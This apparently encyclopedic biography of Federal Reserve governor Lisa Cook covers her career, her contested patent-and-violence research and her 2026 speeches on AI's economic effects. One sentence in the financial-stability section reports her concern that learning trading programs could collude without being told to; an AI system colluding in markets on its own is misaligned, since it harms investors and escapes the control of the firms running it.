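# Lisa D. Cook: from innovation economist to Federal Reserve governor

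## Education and career before the Federal Reserve, 1982 to 2021

Lisa D. Cook is an American economist who has sat since May 2022 on the seven-member Board of Governors that runs the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. She is the first Black woman on the board. Economists first knew her for research on how violence and exclusion reduced invention in the United States. People outside economics mostly know her from the news. In August 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he was firing her over statements on mortgage applications. According to Saphir (2026), in *Fed’s Lisa Cook made history even before battling Trump*, she was the first US central banker any president had tried to fire. Cook denied wrongdoing and sued. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that she could stay while the case continued, and in December 2026 she was still in office.

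The Federal Reserve, or Fed, consists of the Board and twelve regional Reserve Banks. The president nominates the Board's members, called governors, and the Senate confirms them. Cook (2023), in *Nomination hearing*, told the senators considering her for a full term that it lasts 14 years. One term expires every two years, so a president can fill only one seat in that time unless a governor leaves early. Cook's term runs to January 2038. Governors also vote on interest rates as members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), alongside five of the Reserve Bank presidents. The committee steers the rate at which banks lend to one another overnight, and its decisions affect mortgages, car loans and credit cards, as Bluestein, Beam and Trubey (2026) explain in *Who is Lisa Cook*. By law the Fed has two goals, maximum employment and stable prices, known as the dual mandate. These can conflict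 because higher rates tend to bring inflation down partly by slowing hiring. Congress wrote the goals into law in the late 1970s. Senator Sherrod Brown, in the Senate Banking Committee's *Nominations of Sarah Bloom Raskin, Lisa Denell Cook, and Philip Nathan Jefferson* (2022), traced them to the Full Employment and Balanced Growth Act of 1978 and to the civil rights advocates who had campaigned for it.

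### From philosophy to economics

Cook grew up in Milledgeville, Georgia, where she and her sisters were among the first Black students in the local schools. She came to economics late. She told Times Higher Education in *Interview with Lisa Cook* (2021) that she studied philosophy and physics at Spelman College, a historically Black women's college in Atlanta. Her 1986 degree was in philosophy, the only subject her curriculum vitae lists for it. She spent her third year in Strasbourg and won a Truman Scholarship, a federal award for students who plan to enter public service.

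She then became the first Spelman graduate to win a Marshall Scholarship, which pays for Americans to study in Britain, and took a second bachelor's degree, in philosophy, politics and economics, at Oxford in 1988. A course in mathematical economics there nearly put her off the subject because she found it easy. She enjoyed the problems, which struck her as calculus word problems, but her family of teachers and academics had left her with the idea that one should master something difficult.

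In the late 1980s Cook went to the Université Cheikh Anta Diop in Dakar, Senegal, to study African philosophy, in particular African concepts of time. The price of a pen there turned her toward economics. She told the Minneapolis Fed in October 2018 that one of her first purchases was a Bic ballpoint, which cost ten dollars. In the United States a dollar bought about ten of them. Students needed pens to write their examinations, and Cook knew how little most families earned. She could not use philosophy to explain the hundredfold difference in price.

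At the end of the stay she climbed part of Mount Kilimanjaro, paired by chance with a Cambridge-trained economist. Over about five hours he persuaded her that she would need economics to answer the questions she was now asking. He also warned her against returning to Oxford if she wanted an American career, because US departments would expect more quantitative work, above all econometrics, the statistical methods economists use to test claims against data.

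American departments were less encouraging. *The Accidental Economist* (Khang 2020), a profile in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, reports that mostly male graduate students at the leading schools Cook visited discouraged her from taking a doctorate. It also reports that at two dinner parties for prospective students, someone challenged her to prove that she could do mathematics. Donald J. Harris, the first Black economist to earn tenure at Stanford, was an exception. Cook enrolled at the University of California, Berkeley.

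### Banking in Russia

Cook's main advisers at Berkeley were Barry Eichengreen, an economic historian of money and finance, and Gregory Grossman, a specialist on the Soviet economy. David Romer, a macroeconomist, and Dwight Jaffee sat on her dissertation committee. Her dissertation, *Three essays on internal and external credit markets* (1997), examined why banking had stayed underdeveloped in Russia both before the 1917 revolution and after the collapse of the Soviet Union. Khang summarizes her explanation as the absence of property rights.

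In a 1999 article in the *Journal of Business Venturing* on how small Russian firms financed themselves, Cook examined trade credit, in which suppliers deliver goods now and wait for payment. Whether a small firm needs trade credit depends partly on property rights, because a bank that lends to a stranger wants something it can take if the borrower stops paying, such as a building or a stock of goods. That works only if the borrower can prove ownership and a court will enforce the bank's claim. Where title is doubtful or the courts are weak, a cautious bank lends to people it already knows, or charges so much that few can afford the loan. A small firm without connections then has to fund its growth from its own earnings or rely on trade credit.

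Comparing the two periods is a reasonable research design. Tsarist and post-Soviet Russia differed in most respects, so a weakness common to both points towards something they shared. But the comparison is weak evidence about causes. Russia in the 1990s had many other reasons for bad banks, including inflation that raised prices more than twentyfold in 1992, and there is no way to observe how its banks would have done with secure property rights.

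During Cook's fieldwork in Russia, several of the bankers she was due to interview disappeared, according to a *Planet Money* recording that NPR (2025) rebroadcast. Her Russian contacts complained that nobody in the country was inventing anything, though Russia had patent laws. At Berkeley, Cook had learned the growth theory of Paul Romer (no relation to David), who later won a Nobel Prize for explaining how ideas drive long-run growth. She has called him, half joking, her first informal dissertation adviser, who told her what to stay away from. Many economists concluded from such work that a government that protected intellectual property would get innovation in return, but Cook told NPR that this "seemed naive" to her.

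The weaker form of her objection is that a patent law nobody enforces will do nothing for growth, which few economists would dispute. The stronger form, which Khang reports, is that besides patent protection, people need the rule of law and some confidence in their physical safety before they will put years into an invention. Cook could draw that idea from Russia but could not test it there. She needed two groups of inventors living under the same patent system, one exposed to violence with little legal protection and the other reasonably secure. She found them in Black and white Americans around 1900, and her patent studies grew from that comparison. In Tatler's *Dr. Lisa D. Cook on Economics and Inequities*, a school newspaper interview, she later described this work as one inquiry into the rule of law, property rights and growth, which began with banks and moved on to patents.

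Not everyone saw at the time how Cook's research topics were connected. Eichengreen recalled that before the papers appeared in print, people wondered how serious someone could be who moved between Russian history, African development and race.

### Harvard, the Treasury and the Hoover Institution

From August 1997 to August 2002 Cook was at Harvard as a visiting assistant professor at the Kennedy School of Government and deputy director for Africa research at the Center for International Development. She wrote papers on Ghana and Tunisia as export platforms, places where firms manufacture mainly for sale abroad, and was editor and lead author of the World Economic Forum's *Africa Competitiveness Report* for 2000 and 2001. With the economist Jeffrey Sachs, a Harvard colleague, she wrote a chapter on foreign aid and advised the governments of Nigeria and Rwanda, according to the Institute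 for New Economic Thinking. The advice to Rwanda concerned its programs with the International Monetary Fund. She continued to study Nigeria, writing about its community banks in 2003 and later examining whether the 2005 banking reforms had made the system more stable and given poor people better access to it.

Cook spent one of her Harvard years in government. From September 2000 to September 2001 she was senior adviser on finance and development at the US Treasury, on a fellowship from the Council on Foreign Relations. She started under Bill Clinton and finished under George W. Bush. In *Statement of Lisa D. Cook*, Cook (2022) told senators that she had served under presidents of both parties. The Republican part of that claim rested on about eight months at the Treasury.

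Cook moved in September 2002 to the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research center at Stanford, where she was a National Fellow and then a research fellow until July 2005. Her official Federal Reserve biography, *Lisa D. Cook*, places Stanford before Harvard, but the dates in her curriculum vitae put it after.

### Michigan State University

In August 2005 Cook joined Michigan State University as an assistant professor of economics and international relations. She became an associate professor with tenure in July 2013. She was probably promoted to full professor between October 2018, when the Minneapolis Fed still introduced her as an associate professor, and September 2020, when the Economic Club of New York's *Lisa D. Cook* (2020) called her a professor.

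Cook continued to study Africa. In a 2009 paper, "Metals or Management?", she and Laura Beny asked why growth on the continent had risen from about 1.8 percent a year in the 1980s to 4.4 percent in the early 2000s. One explanation was that governments had reformed, bringing budgets and inflation under control and freeing their financial systems. Another was luck, in the form of high prices for oil, copper and other exports. They found that both had contributed. Nine years later, Cook said that a commodity boom hides bad management, and only a downturn shows which governments were competent and which were lucky. She and Beny had begun to update the data for the years after the 2008 financial crisis, and she guessed that management would prove more important. She cited Botswana, which relied on diamonds but spent the revenue on schools and health.

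Cook was teaching macroeconomics in Michigan during the financial crisis in the fall of 2008 when she saw a long line outside her office window. A colleague explained that these were their students, waiting for a food pantry because they or their parents had lost jobs. She told the Senate Banking Committee that she decided then to devote her skills to reducing the risk of such crises. She studied how Michigan households coped with the recession, and won grants for that work, but most of what she published over the following decade concerned invention, lynching, segregation and names.

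### A year at the Council of Economic Advisers

Cook spent August 2011 to August 2012 away from Michigan, working at the White House as a senior economist for the Council of Economic Advisers. She covered international finance, entrepreneurship and innovation. The council is a small office with three members and a staff drawn largely from universities. It advises the president on the economy and prepares the annual *Economic Report of the President*, but has no power to set policy.

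The main concern in international finance that year was the eurozone debt crisis. Greece, Ireland and Portugal had needed rescue loans, and investors doubted whether larger countries could keep borrowing. European banks held large amounts of their governments' debt, so a government's financial trouble quickly spread to the banks. The United States was exposed through its exports to Europe and its banks' dealings there. The subject was familiar to Cook, whose dissertation had dealt with credit markets, but she now worked for a government that had to respond within weeks. Her curriculum vitae lists two contributions to the council's report of February 2012, one on what the euro crisis meant for the United States and the other on small businesses in the recovery.

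### The summer program and the 2020 transition

In January 2016, Cook began helping to lead a summer program run by the American Economic Association, the main professional body for US economists. The program prepares undergraduates, many from groups underrepresented in the profession, for doctoral study. Her curriculum vitae lists the titles of co-director and director without dating the change, and the Fed's biography lists her as director from 2018 to 2021.

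At a conference in Berkeley in 2018, the economist Shelly Lundberg reported that 1.6 percent of full professors in doctorate-granting departments were African American and fewer than 15 percent were women. Cook spoke next. When she saw the audience, mostly women in graduate school, she dropped her prepared remarks and had everyone stand and sing two verses of "This Little Light of Mine".

Cook demanded more of the summer students than that story suggests. She first wanted to persuade them that economics dealt with problems they cared about, and used her own papers on lynching and on Black names as examples. She then turned to methods, because encouragement, she said, would not help anyone who arrived at graduate school unprepared. She also told students that Amazon and Google were hiring economists. In the same 2018 interview, while discussing who gets to be an economist, she mentioned in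 passing that she worried about what economists might do at those companies, because they have biases of their own and "algorithms will amplify those biases".

In 2019, one of her recruits, Anna Gifty Opoku-Agyeman, wrote a *New York Times* article with Cook about how the profession treats Black women. They cited the association's survey of more than 9,000 members, in which 62 percent of Black women reported racial discrimination, gender discrimination or both. Members elected Cook to the association's executive committee that year.

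Cook also worked on presidential transitions, in which the president-elect sends teams into federal agencies before the inauguration to learn what each agency is doing and which decisions are pending. For Barack Obama's transition, she led the team on the World Bank and co-led the one on the Treasury's international work. After Joe Biden's victory in November 2020, she was deputy lead of the team that reviewed the Federal Reserve and the other banking and securities regulators.

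Cook knew the Fed fairly well before she joined its Board. She had done research at the Reserve Banks of Minneapolis, New York and Philadelphia early in her career, had been a visiting scholar at the Chicago bank, and had advised an institute on opportunity and growth at the Minneapolis bank. She had also sat on the boards of a community lender in Grand Rapids and the Federal Home Loan Bank of Indianapolis, which lends to local banks and other mortgage lenders. In 2021 she won election as a director of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Patrick Toomey, the senior Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, said she had held that seat for two weeks when Biden nominated her to the Board in January 2022.

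## Research on patents, violence and who gets to invent

Cook's patent studies belong to the economics of innovation, the study of what makes people invent and how invention raises output. Economists can seldom observe invention itself, so they count patents. Each patent lists a name, a place and a date, and US records go back to 1790. Counting patents is still common. For example, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, count a firm's patents to measure its ideas.

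Patent counts are a crude measure of invention. Not every invention can be patented, and inventors do not patent everything they could. George Washington Carver, famous for his work on peanuts, held only three patents. Patents also vary enormously in value. Clancy, in *Can we learn about innovation from patent data?*, cites a study of US patents granted in 1994. Their owners gave up 20 percent of them after four years rather than pay the renewal fee, and almost 60 percent before the full term. The statistician Andrew Gelman, discussing a different paper in *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* (2025), wished that paper had used the word "patents" instead of "innovation".

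Patents suited Cook's research because people who distrust the courts have less reason to apply for one. But a fall in Black patenting could mean either fewer inventions or the same inventions without patents.

### Finding the inventors

In *Violence and economic activity* (2014), Cook asked whether lynchings, riots and segregation laws had reduced patenting by Black Americans between 1870 and 1940. Patent records do not give an inventor's race, so she first had to identify the Black inventors.

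Most of the names in Cook's data came from Henry Baker, a Black patent examiner. Baker had compiled the list of Black patent holders that Representative George Washington Murray read into the Congressional Record in 1894, according to the USPTO's *Found on Baker's list*. In 1900 and 1913, he asked 9,000 of the country's 12,000 patent attorneys and agents about Black clients. His surveys supply about 65 percent of Cook's data but stop in 1914.

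To extend her data to 1940, Cook tried matching patents to the census, which, unlike patents, records race. This identified just eight people, because patents gave only a town and Black inventors mostly had the same names as inventors of British descent. She then built an index of names common among Black Americans, but it kept picking out white New Englanders. With Trevon Logan and John Parman, she later documented a set of distinctively Black men's names in the decades after the Civil War. In *Research Projects*, Parman describes a 2022 paper in which the three looked for the names' roots before the war.

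Cook found the patents by first listing Black Americans who might have invented something, using obituaries, letters, directories of doctors and engineers, and the programs of "Negro Day" at scientific fairs. She then searched the patent records for them and dropped anyone she could not match to a single patentee. She ended up with 726 patents, and two-thirds of the inventors had just one.

Cook almost certainly missed many patents by Black inventors. In *Reassessing the Contributions of Black Inventors to the Golden Age of Innovation*, Andrews and Rothwell (2023) used software to link patents to the census and found 927 by Black inventors in seven census years. From these they estimated 50,772 for the whole period, seventy times Cook's count. But their method can overcount. If three men called John Smith lived in a town and one was Black, it credits a third of a John Smith patent to a Black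 inventor, which is too much where white men were more likely to patent. Mistaken links would also tend to make Black and white patenting rates in the North look alike, which is one of the article's main findings. Andrews and Rothwell report similar patterns when they count only patents with no white candidate. The true total is unknown but presumably lies between the two figures.

### The drop in 1900

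Critics think the undercount in Cook's data varied from year to year, whereas a constant undercount would do little harm to her argument. In her data, Black patenting climbs through the 1890s and falls sharply around 1900. In February 2022, after her nomination to the Fed, an anonymous Twitter user pointed out that 1900 was also the cutoff of a survey that supplied much of the data. Brunet (2022), writing for the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation, collected the reactions. Gelman noted that a newer dataset from the Brookings Institution, which Andrews and Rothwell helped build, showed no such spike. Harald Uhlig, a University of Chicago macroeconomist who had clashed with Cook in 2020 over his criticism of Black Lives Matter, wrote that one had to reject either the Brookings data or Cook's findings, and that he leaned toward rejecting Cook's findings. He also complained that she had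 not discussed the problem. Uhlig (2022) later took down the longer version of his critique, which he said had become a distraction, and left only his arguments in the *Wall Street Journal*.

Uhlig overstated his case. The paper does discuss undercounting, but it doesn't discuss the date of the survey as a cause of the drop. The Brookings dataset doesn't settle the matter either, because it covers only census years. Andrews and Rothwell write that using it to study year-to-year changes would be "inappropriate". In Brookings' *The Black innovators who elevated the United States*, they and a colleague say they are building on Cook's research.

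The best reply came from Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, who told Brunet that his department had given Cook a hard time on this point when she presented the paper, and that she had persuaded them the drop was real. He said people who had patented in the 1890s, and should have kept patenting in the 1900s, had stopped. This is a good test because it follows inventors already on the list, but it rests on a small group because so many of them patented only once. Cook also found that the founding of Black newspapers slowed after 1900, using data that did not depend on Baker's surveys.

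So the drop is probably partly real, but that does not show that violence caused it. In an earlier abstract, for *Networks and Innovation*, Cook had linked the same decline to Black inventors' access to professional networks.

### Violence and patents, year by year

Cook used three measures of violence. For lynchings, she combined several lists, which together give 842 Black victims in the 1890s and 123 in the 1930s. For riots, she counted only major ones with national press coverage, but the paper's totals differ. Its table by decade adds up to 38, the regression data contain 35, and a passage on the rioters' motives mentions 27. The third measure was new state segregation laws. Cook took these as a sign of latent violence, since everyone knew what would happen to people who broke them. The laws also directly restricted access to patent attorneys, who were all white and had offices in districts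 closed to Black clients.

Her first set of regressions covers the country as a whole from 1882, when the lynching data begin, to 1940. In simplified form:

change in log patents per person = a + b₁ × change in log lynchings per person + b₂ × riots + b₃ × new segregation laws + b₄ × (1 in 1921, otherwise 0) + controls for the state of the economy

Among Black inventors, a 1 percent rise in lynchings was associated with a fall of about 0.9 percent in patents. A major riot was associated with a fall of about 13 percent among Black inventors and about 2 percent among white inventors. Segregation laws had no measurable effect. The estimates for Black inventors are based on 56 yearly observations and are imprecise. The plausible range for the lynching estimate runs from almost zero to twice its value.

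Cook gives 1921 its own term in the equation because of the Tulsa massacre, in which a white mob killed between 100 and 300 people and destroyed 1,256 homes. The head of the NAACP asked President Harding to intervene, but he declined. Cook argues that this showed Black Americans the federal government would not protect them. She estimates that Black patenting that year was about 40 percent below what the rest of the equation predicts. But the term fits a single data point, so it also picks up anything else unusual about Black patenting in 1921.

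Journal reviewers kept asking why an inventor would care about a lynching in another state, Cook told Childs (2020) of NPR. To explain, she had to write what amounted to a second paper on Black history, and publication took ten years. Her answer was that newspapers spread the fear everywhere, and the national regressions depend on that being true.

In *Theories, Facts, and Lisa Cook*, the growth theorist Paul Romer defends the study's design. He argues that many things affect patenting by both Black and white inventors, while racial violence would affect only Black inventors, so a gap that opens between the two groups shows the effect of violence. This comparison rules out booms, recessions and changes in patent law as explanations, but not a change in how completely Cook's sources recorded Black inventors, which would open the same gap.

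The most damaging criticism came from Michael Wiebe, a data scientist who began questioning the paper as a graduate student in 2020. In *Can We Detect the Effects of Racial Violence on Patenting?*, Wiebe (2024) concluded that Cook's results are unreliable and her conclusions "uninformative". He explained why in The Daily Economy's *Flawed Research of Fed Governor Lisa Cook*. Patents took 1.4 years on average to go from application to grant, so if the Tulsa massacre discouraged inventors, applications should have fallen in 1921 and grants a year or so later. Wiebe tested for both effects using Cook's data on racial violence and found neither. He also added up her state-level patents to get a second national series, which contains 702 patents, compared with 672 in the one she used. The correlation with violence disappears in this second series.

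If the effect were as large as Cook's estimates suggest, it should not vanish when 30 patents are added.

### How 726 patents became 1,132 missing ones

The paper's best-known claim, made in its abstract, is that violence accounts for more than 1,100 "missing" patents, compared with the 726 that Black inventors obtained. The exact figure, 1,132, comes from a second set of regressions, which relate the number of Black patents in a state each year to lynchings, riots and segregation laws there, controlling for factors such as illiteracy and the number of firms. Cook reports that lynchings and riots are associated with an average decline of 0.4 patents per state per year. She does not show how she gets from that decline to the total, but multiplying 0.4 patents by 48 states and 59 years gives about 1,132.

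This multiplication is hard to defend because the 0.4 is close to the regression's estimate for one additional riot, and most states had no riot in most years. The usual way to estimate a loss is to multiply each coefficient by the violence that actually occurred. In Cook's first state regression, each riot reduces patents by 0.43, so 35 riots account for about 15 missing patents. One lynching per 100,000 residents reduces patents by 0.058, and the average rate in her data was 0.2, which comes to about 33 missing patents over all states and years. The total of roughly 50 leaves out the effect of fear that spread across state lines, which Cook thought more important than the local effect. But a state-level coefficient cannot measure that effect, so it cannot justify the larger number either.

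The state regressions also rest on thin data. They use 430 observations, which Wiebe puts at 13 percent of the possible combinations of state and year, and include only five riots. Econbrowser's *If You Can't Get Somebody on Lack of Qualifications* (2025), a blog post by an economist who overlapped with Cook at Berkeley, replied to Uhlig that plenty of respectable research uses panels with gaps. That is true, but nearly all the combinations missing here must be ones where Cook found no Black patent. The 430 observations contain 702 of the 726 patents, which leaves at most 24 for the other 3,000 or so. Omitting those combinations removes the places where violence might have stopped patenting altogether. It also means the 0.4 comes from states and years that averaged 1.6 patents, but Cook applied it to all states and years, which averaged about a quarter of a patent.

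The paper's other summary figures do not match its figure of 1,132 lost patents, which would mean that violence cut Black patenting by about 60 percent. The reduction is more than 15 percent a year in the introduction and 1 percent a year, or about one year's worth of patents in total, in the conclusion. *Domestic Terrorism and Economic Activity* (2008), an earlier version, put it at 50 percent.

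Cook has not publicly answered Wiebe in detail. Econ Journal Watch, which published his article in 2024, carried no reply from her, though the same issue included a reply to another piece. In 2022 her defenders mostly argued about what the criticism meant for her nomination. Claudia Sahm, a former Fed economist, announced a balanced report on the critiques, then wrote a few days later that the law does not require a governor to have written a flawless paper.

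The dataset remains the most careful list of known Black inventors of the period, though it does not include all of them. The finding that they mostly worked outside the South also holds up. Andrews and Rothwell confirm it with different data, in which Black northerners were 8.3 times as likely to patent as Black southerners, compared with a ratio of 3.1 for white Americans. One would expect a larger gap among Black Americans if Jim Crow suppressed invention, though the people who moved north may also have been more inventive to begin with. The yearly effects of riots and lynchings are unproven, and the 1,132 figure is not reliable enough to cite. Wiebe thinks violence probably did reduce Black patenting but argues that this paper does not show it.

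### Inventors since 1970

"The Idea Gap in Pink and Black", a 2010 working paper by Cook and Chaleampong Kongcharoen, identified women and Black Americans among US patent holders and compared how much they patented and how often they brought inventions to market. From 1970 to 2006, Black inventors received about 6 patents per million people, women about 40, and US inventors overall 235. Among patent holders, the gaps in commercialization were smaller than earlier studies had suggested. But in 2018 Cook told the Minneapolis Fed that the women and Black inventors who had succeeded commercially were probably "unicorns", and that the gap was not closing as the 2010 analysis had implied.

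In *Closing the Innovation Gap in Pink and Black*, Cook, Gerson and Kuan (2022) used a national survey of new doctorates from 1980 to 2019, along with patent and commercialization data, and found persistent gaps in training, invention and commercialization. In a 2026 paper, Yimfor and co-authors found that Black employees of innovative firms patent at one-fifth the rate of colleagues in similar jobs, but that the Patent Office approves their applications at nearly the same rate, so the gap arises before anyone files. Cook had seen a hint of this in the older records, where Black and white inventors waited equally long for a patent after applying.

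With Yanyan Yang, Cook also estimated how much the economy would gain if more women and Black Americans took part in invention. The estimates ranged from under 1 percent to a few percent of GDP per person. Any such figure requires guesses about how many more inventions there would be and how much each would add to output. The second guess is less certain, since Fort and colleagues find that American firms now get more patents for each unit of research than they used to, while productivity growth has stayed fairly flat.

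### Lynching records and the Green Books

Cook's difficulties with the lynching data led to a 2012 article in which she compared the existing lists and argued for merging them into a national database. The list that scholars used most recorded 2,806 victims but covered only some southern states, from 1882 to 1930. The Tuskegee Institute's broader list counted Mexican and Chinese victims as white. Historians have found that mobs lynched nearly 600 Mexicans between 1848 and 1928, equal to almost half the number of victims Tuskegee listed as white.

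She also studied how segregation worked in ordinary business. *Overcoming Discrimination by Consumers during the Age of Segregation* (2012) draws on the advertising records of Garrett Morgan, the Black inventor of a gas mask and a traffic light. Morgan's advertisements showed white or racially ambiguous men wearing the mask. At demonstrations he posed as a Native American chief and introduced "Garrett Morgan" as his assistant. When fire chiefs in southern cities found out who he was, their orders fell sharply.

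The evidence on customers comes from the Green Books, travel guides that told Black motorists which hotels, restaurants and garages would serve them. Cook, Maggie Jones, Logan and David Rosé digitized the guides and mapped more than 4,000 businesses listed between 1938 and 1964. In cities with federal maps grading neighborhoods for mortgage risk, nearly 70 percent of the businesses were in areas with the lowest grade. They then used deaths in the Second World War as a natural experiment. More businesses began serving Black customers in places where more white men had died and white customers were therefore scarcer.

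## Appointment to the Federal Reserve and views on AI, 2022 to 2026

When President Biden nominated Cook to the Board in January 2022, inflation was near its highest in four decades and each party held half the Senate. Patrick Toomey, who led the Republican opposition, said Cook had almost no experience in monetary policy. He also called her too partisan, pointing to her tweets and her support for reparations, and accused her of trying to silence people who disagreed with her, as in her 2020 dispute with Uhlig. Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Banking Committee, answered that her critics held her to standards they did not apply to other nominees. Supporters also cited her work on banking and financial crises and her time at the Treasury and the White House.

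Toomey was right that Cook had published little on how central banks set rates. But governors also supervise banks and watch for financial crises, which was closer to what she had studied. A research record in monetary policy was not a usual requirement either. Jerome Powell, the chair at the time, had trained as a lawyer.

The committee tied, so Democrats needed an extra vote of the full Senate to bring the nomination to the floor. On 10 May 2022 the Senate confirmed Cook 51 to 50, with Vice President Kamala Harris breaking the tie. Cook was filling the remainder of a term that ended in January 2024, so Biden had to nominate her again. The Senate confirmed her to a full term in September 2023 by 51 to 47.

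### Votes on interest rates

Cook did not vote against an FOMC rate decision until October 2026. She joined while the committee was raising rates quickly, and supported the increases that took its target to between 5.25 and 5.5 percent by July 2023. She then supported the cuts of 2024 and 2025, which lowered the target to between 3.5 and 3.75 percent. In July 2025 two governors, Michelle Bowman and Christopher Waller, wanted to start cutting sooner, according to American Banker's *Fed's Cook warns against assuming AI will counter inflation*. Cook and the eight other voting members chose to wait.

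Her speeches are a better guide to what she thought than her votes, which are weak evidence because governors have mostly voted with the chair in recent decades. Irwin (2026) points out in *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents* that this habit has weakened since 2024.

In July 2026 Cook voted to hold rates to give recent trends more time to play out (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Cook ready to hike rates 'if necessary'*). A week later, in Anchorage, she said that inflation was the larger risk and that she was "prepared to act by raising rates" (The Standard, 2026, *Fed's Cook ready to raise rates if inflation doesn't start easing*). On 16 September the committee voted unanimously for a quarter-point increase, the first in three years, to between 3.75 and 4 percent. Six weeks later Cook dissented because she wanted another increase. By then AI was a large part of her case for higher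 rates, which it had not been at the start of the year.

### A general-purpose technology

Cook was interested in AI before she joined the Fed. She spoke at an economists' conference on it in Toronto in 2018, added machine learning to the summer program she directed, and used it in her own research. As a governor, she co-founded a network for sharing AI research across the Federal Reserve System. She had formed her basic view of AI and prices by September 2024, when investingLive's *More from Fed's Cook* (2024) summarized it. She thought AI could raise inflation in the short run because of high demand, and lower it in the long run by making workers more productive.

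She developed this in *AI* (July 2025), a speech to the National Bureau of Economic Research. Cook called AI a general-purpose technology, the economists' term for inventions such as the printing press and electric power that spread through the whole economy, keep improving, and lead to further inventions. She was most interested in AI's potential to lead to further inventions. In Paul Romer's growth theory, ideas matter so much because any number of people can use one without using it up. A technology that helps people find ideas faster could therefore raise growth for a long time, whereas one that only makes existing work cheaper raises output once.

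Cook later added that AI "democratizes innovation" by giving everyone analytical tools that only experts had before. Her own research gives some reason for caution, because the Black inventors she studied lacked physical safety, legal protection and access to patent attorneys, which better analytical tools would not have provided.

She also said organizations were slow to adopt AI because staff need training and large organizations learn mainly by trying things out. She added that waiting can be rational while the technology is changing, since some of the prompting tricks people learned for older models had already become unnecessary. The FOMC itself, she said, was not using AI to set policy. Fed economists had found that language models confuse first-published economic figures with later revisions, a good reason for care because it makes the models unreliable for judging what policymakers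 could have known at the time.

The speech was noncommittal on interest rates. AI could push prices up or down, and Cook did not say which effect would dominate or when. The following month, she warned against assuming that AI would lower inflation.

### Unemployment without slack

Cook was more specific when she spoke to business economists in Washington on 24 February 2026. In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (2026), she said that the economy might be approaching "the most significant reorganization of work in generations". She expected new occupations to appear eventually, noting that 60 percent of today's occupations did not exist in 1940, but said that jobs could disappear before the new ones arrived. Employers already wanted fewer coders, and unemployment among recent graduates had risen, though the overall unemployment rate was still 4.3 percent.

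The Fed normally responds to rising unemployment by cutting interest rates. Cook was concerned that this might not work if AI was the cause. A cut makes borrowing cheaper, so households and firms spend more, and firms hire to meet the extra demand. That helps when there is slack, meaning unused labor and capacity that more spending could put to work without raising inflation, but unemployment caused by AI might not be slack.

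The numbers in this example are invented, except for the 4.3 percent unemployment rate. Suppose 43 people in a labor force of 1,000 are unemployed, and that this is the lowest number consistent with stable inflation. Ten more people then lose their jobs.

| | Start | Customers cut spending | AI replaces ten workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Lowest rate consistent with stable inflation | 4.3% | 4.3% | 5.3% |
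| Slack | none | 1 point | none |

If the ten workers lost their jobs because customers stopped buying, a rate cut can bring customers back, and employers can then rehire the workers. If AI now does their work, output has not fallen and their old jobs are gone. A rate cut still raises spending, but firms that want to expand need, say, nurses and electricians, who already have jobs. These firms bid up wages and then raise prices, and most of the ten remain unemployed. Cook concluded that the Fed would face a tradeoff between unemployment and inflation, and that education and workforce programs might be better suited to the problem.

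The real case would probably fall between the two columns. If half of the ten could move quickly into other work, there would be half a point of slack and some room for a rate cut. If AI raised the economy's capacity faster than spending grew, there could be slack even among the workers it had displaced. But the Fed would see only the 5.3 percent. Treating it all as slack would cause inflation, while treating none of it as slack would leave people out of work unnecessarily. Wages and job vacancies would help distinguish the cases, but only after some months.

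Bloomberg's *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss* (2026) led with Cook's warning about jobs. The same day, Waller dismissed a widely read report on AI's threat to jobs as overstated.

### The neutral rate

In February, Cook also discussed the neutral rate, the interest rate consistent with maximum employment and stable inflation. Nobody can observe it, but it determines whether a given policy rate slows or stimulates the economy. When firms want to invest more, keeping total spending in line with what the economy can produce requires a higher rate. Cook thought the neutral rate might have risen since before the pandemic, because companies were investing heavily in data centers and chips even though rates were high by the standards of the previous 20 years.

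For example, the Fed's interest rate target in February was about 3.6 percent. If the neutral rate was 3 percent, the target was about 0.6 percentage points above it and was restraining the economy. If AI investment had raised the neutral rate to 3.5 percent, the same target was barely restraining the economy.

Cook gave two reasons why the neutral rate might later fall. The first was inequality. Well-off people save more of each extra dollar, so if AI shifts income toward them, there are more savings to lend and less consumer spending, and both lower the neutral rate. The second was the arrival of the productivity gains themselves, which is harder to accept as a general rule. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, argued in November that permanently faster productivity growth would instead raise interest rates, because firms would want to invest more (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh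 grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*). If AI lifts productivity to a higher level and the building then stops, the demand for funds drops back, as Cook suggested. If AI keeps speeding up growth, Jefferson is probably right.

AI's present effect on interest rates is also smaller than one might expect from the sums spent on data centers. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) found that this investment pushes rates up, but that weaker housing investment was offsetting it for now.

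### Risks to the financial system

Cook chairs the Board's Committee on Financial Stability. Much of her May 2026 speech at Stanford, *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System* (2026), was about how AI might affect banks and markets. She thought AI would help overall, because growth makes debts easier to repay.

One risk was in trading. Older trading programs follow fixed rules, while newer ones learn from experience and can read text such as news reports. If many of them learn the same lessons, they may all sell at once, or they may learn to collude without being told to. Cook also cited a laboratory study by two Fed economists in which AI agents were less prone than people to copy others when making investment decisions. But agents built on the same model could still all sell at once if they reached the same decision independently.

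Another risk was already visible in credit markets. After a large AI company introduced products that competed with existing software, investors demanded higher interest to lend to riskier technology firms. Some also withdrew money from funds that had lent to software companies. The companies building data centers were also borrowing heavily, the largest by selling bonds and smaller developers through private lenders. Cook said a long boom in such debt could become a concern, although even under ambitious projections, borrowing would remain below its peak before the 2008 financial crisis.

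She also discussed cyberattacks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had found flaws in widely used software that nobody had been able to detect before. The same ability helps defenders, and Cook left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more. She worried about accidents too, because AI lets firms write code faster than their security reviewers can check it.

### Prices before productivity

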